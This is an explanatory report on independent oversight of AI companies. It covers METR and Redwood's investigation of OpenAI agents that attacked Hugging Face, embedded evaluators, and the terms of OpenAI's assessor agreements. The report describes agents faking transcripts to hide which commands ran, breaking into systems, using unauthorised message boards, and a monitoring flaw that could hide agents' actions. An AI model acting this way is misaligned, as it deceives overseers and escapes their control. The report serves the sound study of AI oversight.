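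An AI reader's oversights are harder to catch than its false alarms, because a human can check a passage it quotes but doesn't know to look for one it missed. AI readers found 96 transcripts in which agents had faked part of the record, so that it showed one command while another had run. An earlier search for deception had missed this behaviour entirely, and the later search still missed at least one known case. If the later search caught 80 per cent of the fakes, the true number would be 120. The team's finding that agents rarely tried to hide from humans is weaker than its finding that they tampered with transcripts, because the AI readers may have overlooked cases of hiding.

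Using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts also created a conflict of interest, because about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR didn't catch the model lying in its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. A rival company's model would have had less in common with the attackers, though OpenAI might not have wanted to send a competitor its raw transcripts.

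METR still thinks it couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI readers. Investigators could measure how reliable the AI readers are by having people read a random sample of the same material without seeing the AI's notes. Because the transcripts are so long, even a small sample could take weeks to read.

### What the team could not settle

Some gaps came from missing evidence. OpenAI replaced the shared package store on 6 July while fixing a security problem, and says this erased the messages on it. The investigation was supposed to cover events from 26 June, but the team saw only one transcript from before the replacement. OpenAI attested that nothing critical to the incident was missing from that period. It had an ordinary reason to replace the store, but outsiders can no longer check what the old one contained.

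The investigators never learned why many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment on 12 July. They also couldn't rule out that some agents had tampered with their transcripts without leaving a trace.

The agreed scope left other gaps. The team was not asked to establish whether the agents had attacked anyone else for other purposes, how they had learned to behave this way, or whether OpenAI's fixes would work. Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's blog, notes that the work began a week before OpenAI gave a talk about the incident at Black Hat, a security conference. In the talk, OpenAI said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and had kept breaking into its own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not examine either matter because both were outside the scope.

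OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the public report. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about the text. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes.

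### How the investigation compares with METR's proposal

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's summary, METR proposed that companies log cases in which agents seriously misbehave and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers should lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly.

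METR wants investigators to establish what happened, including which safeguards were active and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They should then look for the cause, for example by checking whether a particular training run rewarded similar behaviour, and judge whether the company's fixes would address that cause.

| METR's proposal | The investigation at OpenAI |
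|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts of the incident | A bit over 90 per cent of the activity on the main board |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers in some depth |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Causes in training were out of scope |
| Judge whether the planned fixes would work | Out of scope |
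| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, and four weeks from agreement to publication |

The investigation used transcripts and interviews to answer most of the questions about what happened, but it did almost nothing to explain the causes. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. That is a sensible way to treat a dangerous model, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether it would do the same thing again. OpenAI could have offered them supervised experiments instead.

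METR's proposal, which also covers how investigators should share their findings, accepts that a narrower first investigation can give the public basic facts sooner. The investigators' report on OpenAI is best read as one of these. OpenAI published its own report the same day, but the investigators had not seen it beforehand or agreed to confirm its claims. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI still had not disclosed some information.

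### What a few days can establish

A short investigation can prove that something happened, because one authentic transcript can show that an agent attacked a company or falsified a record. It can also show that an official explanation is wrong. But two days would not have been enough even for this incident. The investigators discovered the faked transcripts only on their third visit. Until then, they had also thought the name of the most important coordinating agent referred to a phase of one of the agents' projects.

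They also had the great advantage of knowing which week to examine. Suppose a company has three week-long incidents in a year and reports none of them. Investigators who could read only one randomly chosen week of records would have about a 6 per cent chance of picking a week with an incident. Finding nothing would therefore be very weak evidence that the company had no incidents.

At OpenAI, the investigators knew where to look because the agents had attacked another company. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, kept its own records and published a timeline. METR used the timeline for some of the technical details and could compare it with OpenAI's transcripts. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's internal systems, outsiders would have had no independent record of the attack and might never have known about it.

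## Evaluators who work inside a company for months

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months, so she could be there when something goes wrong that nobody outside has noticed. American regulators have similarly stationed staff at nuclear plants and large banks for decades, with mixed results. At one nuclear plant, inspectors worked for years near a slowly corroding reactor and saw several signs of the corrosion without realising what they meant.

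### What a long stay adds

An evaluator who visits for two days can't tell whether what she sees is unusual. Suppose a company's monitoring system normally flags about 40 actions by AI agents each day. A visitor who sees only five flags in a day might conclude that the agents are well behaved, but someone who has been there for two months would know that five is low and ask whether staff had changed the settings.

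She can also watch managers make decisions instead of reading about them afterwards. The minutes of a meeting about a new model might record that everyone agreed to release it, and leave out that one engineer objected for twenty minutes before giving in. An evaluator who attended would know to talk to that engineer.

When an evaluator stays for months, the company has no single inspection day to prepare for. A company loses little by pausing a forbidden training run for a two-day visit, but pausing it for four months would defeat its purpose. The company would instead have to hide the run from an evaluator who sees its staff every day and may notice that one team is always working on something that isn't on her list of projects.

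The earlier example of a company with three unreported week-long incidents in a year, where one random week of records gave investigators only a 6 per cent chance, shows roughly how much the extra time is worth. If an evaluator stays for 17 weeks and each incident is equally likely to fall in any week, the chance that at least one happens while she is there is

1 − (35/52)^3 ≈ 70 per cent

But she also needs access to the project where the incident happens. If her agreement covers only a quarter of the company's projects, each incident has about an 8 per cent chance of happening during her stay and in a project she can see. The chance that at least one does drops to 23 per cent. Older records could reveal incidents from before she arrived, if the company lets her read them.

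### How evaluators lose their independence

An evaluator who shares an office with people for months will probably come to like some of them. She hears their explanations first and starts to see problems from their side. She also needs their help to get data or understand obscure code, and they may help more slowly if she annoys them. Her employer may hope that the company will renew the agreement. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" when an overseer comes to serve the interests of the organisation she oversees. This can happen without a bribe, and she may not notice it.

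In a 2016 study of nearly 17,000 audits of factories in global supply chains, Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. This suggests that familiarity affects what auditors report, but does not prove it, because some of those factories may have improved after the earlier audit.

Capture also hurts honest companies, because outsiders who can't tell whether an evaluator is still independent will trust her clean reports less. Suppose an independent evaluator would give a clean report to 97 per cent of complying companies and 40 per cent of violators, the same illustrative rates as for the surprise visit, while a captured one would give it to 99 per cent and 85 per cent. Readers who were 80 per cent confident that the company was complying, and who thought the evaluator was equally likely to be independent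 or captured, would be 86 per cent confident after a clean report. If they were sure she was independent, they would be 91 per cent confident.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began its resident inspector programme in the late 1970s and expanded it after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Under the expanded programme, at least two inspectors live near each plant and work only there. They visit the control room, read the logs, sit in on meetings and watch maintenance work.

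The NRC pays the inspectors and bills the plant's owner for their time, but the owner can't pick the inspectors or stop their salaries. Federal regulations require the owner to give them an office and, once they have met the rules on identification, security and radiation, immediate, unfettered access equivalent to that of a regular employee. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Inspectors who already know the plant can therefore visit any part of it unannounced on any day.

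The NRC has limited each inspector's stay at a plant to seven years to keep inspectors from growing too close to the staff. Its managers also visit the plants to check that inspectors remain objective.

These rules didn't prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the cooling water. The corrosion had continued for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant.

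In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that NRC inspectors had known about several signs of the leak, such as filters clogged with boric acid and rust, but had not recognised their importance. The NRC also considered Davis-Besse a good performer, which made its staff less inclined to ask awkward questions. The plant's owner later admitted that its employees had given the NRC false information, and agreed to pay $28 million.

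The inspectors had learned what was normal at Davis-Besse, but by then the plant's normal condition included a serious fault. An evaluator embedded at an AI company could likewise come to see models cheating on their tasks as normal if the staff have grown used to it. Someone new to the company might find the cheating alarming.

Resident inspectors may still be useful despite what happened at Davis-Besse. Every American nuclear plant has them, so it is hard to compare plants with and without them, and a leak that an inspector catches early rarely makes the news.

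### Examiners inside large banks

American regulators, mainly the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also station teams of examiners at the largest banks. By law, an OCC examiner may investigate all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath.

After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, the head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks, staff who were afraid to speak up, and a push for consensus that watered down findings. One employee told him that capture by the banks had set in within the employee's first three weeks on the job. His evidence came from interviews, so it can't show how common the problem was, but the New York Fed had little reason to commission an unfairly harsh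 report on itself.

A later dispute suggested that some of these problems remained. In 2011 the New York Fed assigned a new examiner, Carmen Segarra, to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no proper firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said that her superiors pressed her to change this finding. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months and denied that her finding was the reason. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. When journalists published extracts in 2014, many listeners thought her colleagues sounded timid, but the extracts are too limited to show whether she was right about Goldman.

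Examiners can also fail by not examining the right office. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on trades by its Chief Investment Office, although the OCC had about 65 examiners stationed at the bank. In 2014 the Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the New York Fed had identified risks in that office and planned to examine it, but never did. One reason was that a 2011 reorganisation had moved staff around and lost much of their knowledge of the office. Rotating examiners can keep them independent, but it also loses some of the knowledge that justified stationing them inside the company.

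There is some evidence that closer supervision of banks works. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared banks that ranked among the largest in their Federal Reserve district with similar banks that ranked lower because their districts had larger banks. Supervisors gave more attention to the higher-ranked banks, which made less risky loans and had steadier results but grew no more slowly. The study measured supervision in general, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from having examiners on site.

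### What carries over to AI

Some of these arrangements would be easy to copy. AI evaluators could work in pairs and report to someone who works outside the host's building and hasn't become friendly with the host's staff. A newcomer could join the team every few months, while a longer-serving member stays long enough to pass on what she knows.

Moving evaluators between AI companies would be harder than moving examiners between banks, because an evaluator who goes from one developer to its closest rival still knows the first developer's secrets. Bank examiners learn secrets too, but they can face criminal charges for disclosing them, while an evaluator who works for a private organisation is usually bound only by a contract.

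AI evaluators also have less to measure a company against than nuclear inspectors do. A nuclear plant's licence sets written limits on temperatures, pressures and leaks, and its main equipment stays in place for decades. An AI company may replace its best model within months, and there is no agreed limit on how often a model can try to deceive its users and still count as safe.

The largest difference is legal authority. A nuclear plant can't refuse a resident inspector or remove her for asking too many questions, and the NRC can order the plant to shut down. Embedded evaluators work at AI companies by invitation, on terms they agreed with the company. An evaluator who discovers a dangerous training run can complain and perhaps publish a report, but she can't stop the run. If the company declines to renew her agreement, she loses her access.

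Legal authority doesn't guarantee an evaluator's independence, as the bank examiners showed, but independence is more fragile without it. NRC inspectors can spend up to seven years at one plant, which is long enough to become too attached to it. An AI evaluator on a four-month contract has less time to become attached to the company, but may start worrying about renewal in the second month.

### From September's pledges to November's agreements

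A year before the first agreements, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as evaluations of its models. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports on a broader review that OpenAI piloted from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that never left the premises.

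This long escorted visit was still useful, because the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Even an escort who can keep evaluators out of a room can't easily stop them from noticing mistakes in code they are allowed to read.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making such access permanent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers should slow the improvement of AI so that safety work can keep up. Under the first step of his plan, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains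 them.

Amodei admitted that Anthropic's long safety reports were no substitute for evaluators inside the company. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him as writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He also hoped that permanent evaluators would help companies agree on common standards, because each could then be somewhat confident that its rivals were following them.

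The same day, Altman called independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt the approach too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Anthropic named Accenture as its first partner for embedded evaluation on 18 September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic says embedded evaluators will be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees.

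That is close to what a resident inspector does, but Anthropic also said that many of the details were still undecided. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the arrangement isn't exclusive, and that Anthropic expects AI companies to work with several evaluators. Having several evaluators would make capture less dangerous, provided they look at some of the same evidence and can disagree in public.

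Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR's team gained its employee-like access in October.

### What Apollo and METR asked for

Before OpenAI announced its agreements, two of its future evaluators had said publicly what access they wanted. In late September Apollo Research called for "employee-equivalent access", and on 1 October it added that this access should be deep and persistent. Apollo also wants each evaluation to test specific claims and end in a public report.

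METR was more precise in October. Mother Jones reports that METR wanted outside researchers, ideally, to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. This standard is more useful than a comparison with "an employee" because employees at an AI company don't all have the same access. The evaluator and the company can check whether it is met by finding a researcher who does similar work and listing what that researcher can access.

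METR also proposed a broad survey of misalignment, which is AI behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intended. METR wanted to understand the worst things a developer's agents might plausibly do.

### The four OpenAI agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce builds tools for studying how AI systems behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI calls all four "embedded assessors". ITPro quotes its promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, checkpoints and monitoring systems. These are the terms that OpenAI and the assessors have described:

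| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its own tests miss? | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | What can a model's internals reveal about problems in training? |
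| Team | Six people | Not given | Not given | Interpretability researchers, number not given |
| Length | Four months | Not given | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Not given |
| Access | Relevant code and data, training results, selected models and checkpoints, monitoring systems | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one run | Selected models, alignment tests and results, safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
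| Contact with staff | Approved staff, though Apollo can suggest names | No specific terms given | Approved researchers | No specific terms given |
| Publication | Two reports, which OpenAI can redact | No specific terms given | No results about internal-only models | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well, and it can learn to cheat to get those rewards. METR's assessment covers one such training run. Within that scope, METR would set its own priorities and design its own experiments, so OpenAI couldn't limit it to a prepared set of transcripts. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR assess its monitoring, but they haven't settled the scope of that second assessment.

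Choosing the largest run is sensible, because it probably matters most and a company can't easily claim that a minor project was the largest. But METR's assessment would miss any serious problem that appeared only in a smaller run. OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR's October proposal.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that safeguards could detect the reasoning behind it. The first of its two reports will cover training incentives, and the second will cover the other three claims.

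These claims need different evidence. Apollo can check the first by looking at what training rewarded, and test the second by experimenting on the models. The third is much harder to check because one hidden incident would make it false. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only specified models and periods. Finding no incidents in three months of internal use would be weak evidence about the fourth month.

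OpenAI has promised not to withhold information from Apollo or redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI redacts something, Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions. Each report will also list the questions that Apollo couldn't assess. Readers can learn a lot from this list, particularly if several of the gaps concern the same model.

The rules about employees are stricter. If someone who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. If Apollo can't confirm an employee's statement and OpenAI refuses to attest to it, Apollo can't publish the statement, but it can report the refusal and explain how that limits the findings.

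Requiring support for an employee's claim is reasonable, since insiders can be wrong. But suppose an engineer says that his team switched off a monitor for a week, and the agreed period doesn't cover the logs that would prove it. OpenAI could decline to attest, and the public might learn only that Apollo could not confirm something.

### Is the access like an employee's?

Critics say OpenAI has fallen well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack, where staff send most of their everyday messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, which carries the NPR story, also quotes Korbak, one of the fired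 researchers, who called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly retract.

OpenAI's Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, replied that assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. She has a point, since many employees probably can't query unreleased checkpoints or read the reward data from a training run. But the assessors' access is limited to a few areas, while employees have broader access. Deep access helps evaluators answer the question in their agreement, but they need broader access to discover that they should have asked a different one.

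OpenAI isn't solely responsible for the narrow scopes. Six weeks before the agreement, Apollo Research published a post about four claims that every safety case on scheming must make (a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), so the four questions in the agreement appear to be Apollo's own. A team of six also can't cover everything in four months.

Even so, none of the four initial assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was the first job that Amodei proposed for embedded evaluators. Transluce's planned second assessment would come closest, since it would include information on how test results affect decisions to release models. A company could break its own promises about testing and still pass all four initial assessments if its models behaved well.

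Access to OpenAI's Slack would help evaluators check its official records. A record might list a management review of a model's test results before its approval, while messages from that afternoon show that nobody had opened the file. But Slack also contains customers' secrets, staff members' private business and plans for new products. OpenAI could protect most of this by opening only the channels about safety, training and releases. Or it could let evaluators search everything and keep a record of each result its lawyers withhold. It hasn't announced either arrangement.

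The approved-staff rule is harder to defend. When evaluators work in a building for months, employees can stop them in the corridor and mention what is bothering them. Under Apollo's terms, an unapproved employee can't have a serious conversation with an evaluator until the company knows about it. At a nuclear plant, workers can speak to the resident inspector directly, and federal law prohibits the owner from punishing them for raising safety concerns. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the list, but this doesn't help a nervous employee who wants to come forward, because the assessor has to know whom to ask for.

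There are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, as OpenAI told NPR and Anthropic said in September. The lack of standards explains why the four agreements differ so much, and why both sides might want to start with a small trial. It doesn't explain why evaluators' access is narrower than Altman promised, because he set the standard himself when he compared it to an employee's. The NRC's regulations have used almost the same comparison for decades.

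OpenAI also replied that it expects these relationships to deepen. El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad para investigar la subversión de modelos* reports that Apollo wants employee-level access but regards the agreement as an "ambitious first step" towards it. Transluce's second assessment has a rough date but is still only an intention, and METR's has no agreed scope. Amodei has meanwhile turned to legislation and proposes principles for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

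For now, the critics are right about the breadth of access, and OpenAI is right that the assessors could still find serious problems, as a team of only two researchers did in the summer pilot. Outsiders can judge the promise of deeper access when the first agreements are due for renewal in 2027. They could look at whether evaluators can choose which training runs to examine and talk to staff without the company's knowledge. Slack access will be the easiest to check, because it only requires finding out whether an evaluator has an account.

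## Who chooses, pays and edits the inspectors

An evaluator with months of time, a Slack account and a free choice of training runs can still produce a misleading report. The company may have picked her because she is lenient, and it may pay her, decide whether she comes back next year, or change what she wrote. Reports rarely disclose enough for readers to judge whether any of this happened. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang et al., 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier AI systems for how fully they described the circumstances of the evaluation. The average score for disclosing who chose and paid the evaluators was 0.15 out of 2, the lowest of nine categories. Three reports gave minimal information and the other 17 gave none.

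### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that these arrangements matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants that might pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and could hire a different one the following year.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They randomly selected about half of 473 plants for the new system, while the rest carried on as before. The researchers assigned an auditor at random to each of the selected plants. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly and leave a modest profit. Engineers then went back to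 a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers had independent engineers measure pollution at plants in both groups to check the auditors' reports. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the real figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

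These numbers give a rough idea of how reliable a clean report was, assuming that every violation the old auditors reported was real. Of every 100 plants, 41 complied and passed, and 52 broke the limit and passed, so a plant with a clean report was only 44 per cent likely to be complying. If false passes fell by 80 per cent and nothing else changed, that likelihood would rise to about 80 per cent.

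The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reduction. The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its auditors.

### What an AI scheme could copy

AI companies could adopt flat fees immediately. A central fund would take longer to set up, but it needs no new technology.

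Re-checks would be easier than in Gujarat in one respect. A chimney's emissions vary from week to week, so two honest auditors can get different readings, while a saved checkpoint stays the same for years. A second team could rerun a random tenth of the first team's tests or reread a sample of its transcripts. However, Gujarat's auditors measured quantities with legal limits, whereas two competent evaluators can read the same transcript and disagree about whether a model was deceiving anyone. Re-checks would therefore be better at catching invented results than lenient judgements.

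Random assignment is the hardest part to copy. The world has only a few dozen evaluation organisations, and they have different expertise. SecureBio's biologists, for example, can't do the work of Goodfire's interpretability researchers. A draw for any given question might therefore have two or three entrants, and some of them may have ties to the company. Even a draw among three would stop the company from promising anyone the work. If the company considered an entrant a security risk, it could object publicly and give its reasons.

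An AI scheme would also lack a regulator like Gujarat's, which could punish or close a plant after a bad report. Better incentives might therefore make AI evaluators more truthful without making the companies safer.

### Picking a lenient inspector

In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to vet people who will see its secrets, but it could use the same power to keep out the researcher most likely to find a problem.

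So far there is little sign that companies are choosing lenient assessors. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of OpenAI, considers all four of its assessors good picks. Anthropic has repeatedly invited METR to review its risk reports. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this.

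A company could also hire several evaluators privately and publish only the most favourable report. Suppose each evaluator independently has a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation, as in the earlier example of a surprise visit. A violator that hires three has a 78 per cent chance (1 − 0.6^3) of getting at least one clean report. If all three have to publish, its chance of getting three clean reports is 6 per cent (0.4^3).

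Announcing every evaluation before it starts, as medical researchers do when they register clinical trials, would make a missing report noticeable. Having someone other than the company choose the inspectors would be better still.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, is also its business partner. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Accenture helps large companies adopt Anthropic's models. At the group's launch, the two companies planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude.

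If Accenture's evaluators found a serious problem with Claude, their report could hurt Accenture's own sales, and its consultants might have to explain to clients why they had recommended the product. This could influence the evaluators even if nobody told them to hide anything, since an evaluator who hopes for promotion knows which colleagues bring in the money. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for the evaluation, which gives Accenture a second financial reason to keep Anthropic happy.

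Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding evaluators are unsettled and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Marc Warner, who heads Accenture's Faculty business, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report".

A separate team within Accenture, whose pay doesn't depend on sales to Anthropic's customers, would reduce the conflict. Some conflict would remain because the same shareholders would still own both teams, so a second evaluator without those ties should check some of the same evidence.

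There is no evidence that Accenture has softened a finding, though it has barely begun the work. But a reader of a clean report from Accenture would have trouble telling whether the inspected company was safe or Accenture had softened its findings for a valued client.

### The hope of being invited back

An evaluator that refuses payment is still not fully independent, because it needs the company to grant access. METR's influence comes from studying models and records that few other outsiders can see. A company that disliked METR's last report could choose not to invite it again.

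In their report on the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood admitted to a related worry about deterring other developers. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Reuters reports that in October the companies were considering whether to stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would make it harder for secrets to leak between rivals, but it could also make the pressure on evaluators worse. An evaluator restricted to a single company might lose all her access after one harsh report, a smaller risk for someone who works with four developers.

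The two sides can reduce this leverage by agreeing on the length of the evaluator's stay and the renewal rules before she finds anything. The agreement could run for several years, require the company to give public reasons for ending it early, and let the evaluator publish what she has found so far. The company could still decline to sign another agreement afterwards.

### Who has the last word

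Companies can influence a finished report in several ways, and they have very different effects on what readers can learn.

A veto lets the company stop publication. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and told readers that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of METR's post. Editorial control lets the company change the findings, wording or emphasis. Redaction is narrower, since it lets the company remove only confidential material.

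If the evaluator is honest and the company can veto a report but not edit it, a published clean report is as informative as it would be without the veto, but the company can hide failures. When readers know that an evaluation took place but never see a report, and a veto is the only likely explanation, they should lower their confidence in the company from 80 per cent to about 17 per cent, using the illustrative numbers from the surprise visit. Readers who never heard of the evaluation learn nothing from the missing report. If the company had full editorial control, a violator could turn a bad report into a clean one, so even published reports would be nearly worthless.

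A company that can veto a report can also influence what it says, by offering to allow publication if the evaluator drops a paragraph.

Redaction does less damage if the evaluator can say that it happened and whether it matters. METR's report on four companies included such a notice, but the summer pilot at OpenAI had weaker terms. CNA reports that OpenAI received a 61-page internal report while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. The evaluators said they expected greater transparency in future.

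Publication terms became a subject of public dispute in October 2026. In September, Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had said that they should have "editorial independence". Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and had wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. The companies worried about leaks of trade secrets, and one proposal was for their employees to watch the evaluators at work.

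One source said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. It also said Reuters' description did not accurately characterise all of its discussions, so the description may have been accurate for some.

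OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether there were major redactions. Neither METR's June post nor the summer pilot followed that practice. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The effect of such a clause depends on who decides what is confidential.

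Reuters relied on anonymous sources and described talks that were still changing. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo was better than the terms the sources described, since it rules out redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators is more troubling. Caution with unfamiliar firms is reasonable, but readers also have the least evidence about those firms. If Anthropic treated Faculty as a new evaluator, Anthropic could approve the reports of its own business partner.

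A neutral referee, rather than the company, could settle arguments over redactions by reading the disputed passage and deciding whether it contains a real secret.

### The evaluators' own conditions

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published its open letter on embedded evaluation. More than 200 researchers had signed it by October, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Several signatories run or work for organisations that hope to be evaluators, so they stand to benefit from good terms. The table compares the letter's five conditions with what companies have agreed to so far.

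| Condition | Arrangements by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators, with full editorial control and disclosed conflicts. No ownership by AI companies, no other significant business with them, and no pay that depends on findings | Accenture has a joint business group with Anthropic |
| Several organisations with different expertise, free to say where they disagree with each other or with staff | OpenAI has four assessors, but they are studying different questions |
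| Openness about methods, findings, access and terms, and direct contact with the company's board. Redactions only for a limited time and for specified reasons, such as security or privacy | OpenAI can redact Apollo's reports, but Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |
| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that survives an unflattering report | METR relies on donations, but no general protection exists |
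| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees doing similar risk assessments, and private conversations with staff | METR has access at Anthropic similar to an employee's. OpenAI's agreements are narrower |

AI Evaluator Forum says these conditions should become standard and enforceable. Its example of how to write them down is its own earlier document, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says METR staff contributed to AEF-1, so evaluators have been writing the rules for their own independence.

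SecureBio, which also helped develop AEF-1, explains how it applies the standard. Evaluators should obtain enough access and say when they didn't. They must minimise conflicts of interest and disclose any that remain, and no developer may control them. They choose their own methods and write their own conclusions. Their reports describe the methods in enough detail for readers to interpret the results. They protect sensitive information, but a developer can't use redactions to hide poor performance. SecureBio goes beyond the standard by keeping some of its tests entirely private. It also publishes its own report alongside the company's, so that the company can't quote its findings out of context.

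### Are the evaluators independent enough?

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that the Forum's members are too close to the industry to provide credible oversight. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff who move between all three. He asks whether the public would trust an oil-industry evaluator funded by a charity with similar ties to BP and Shell.

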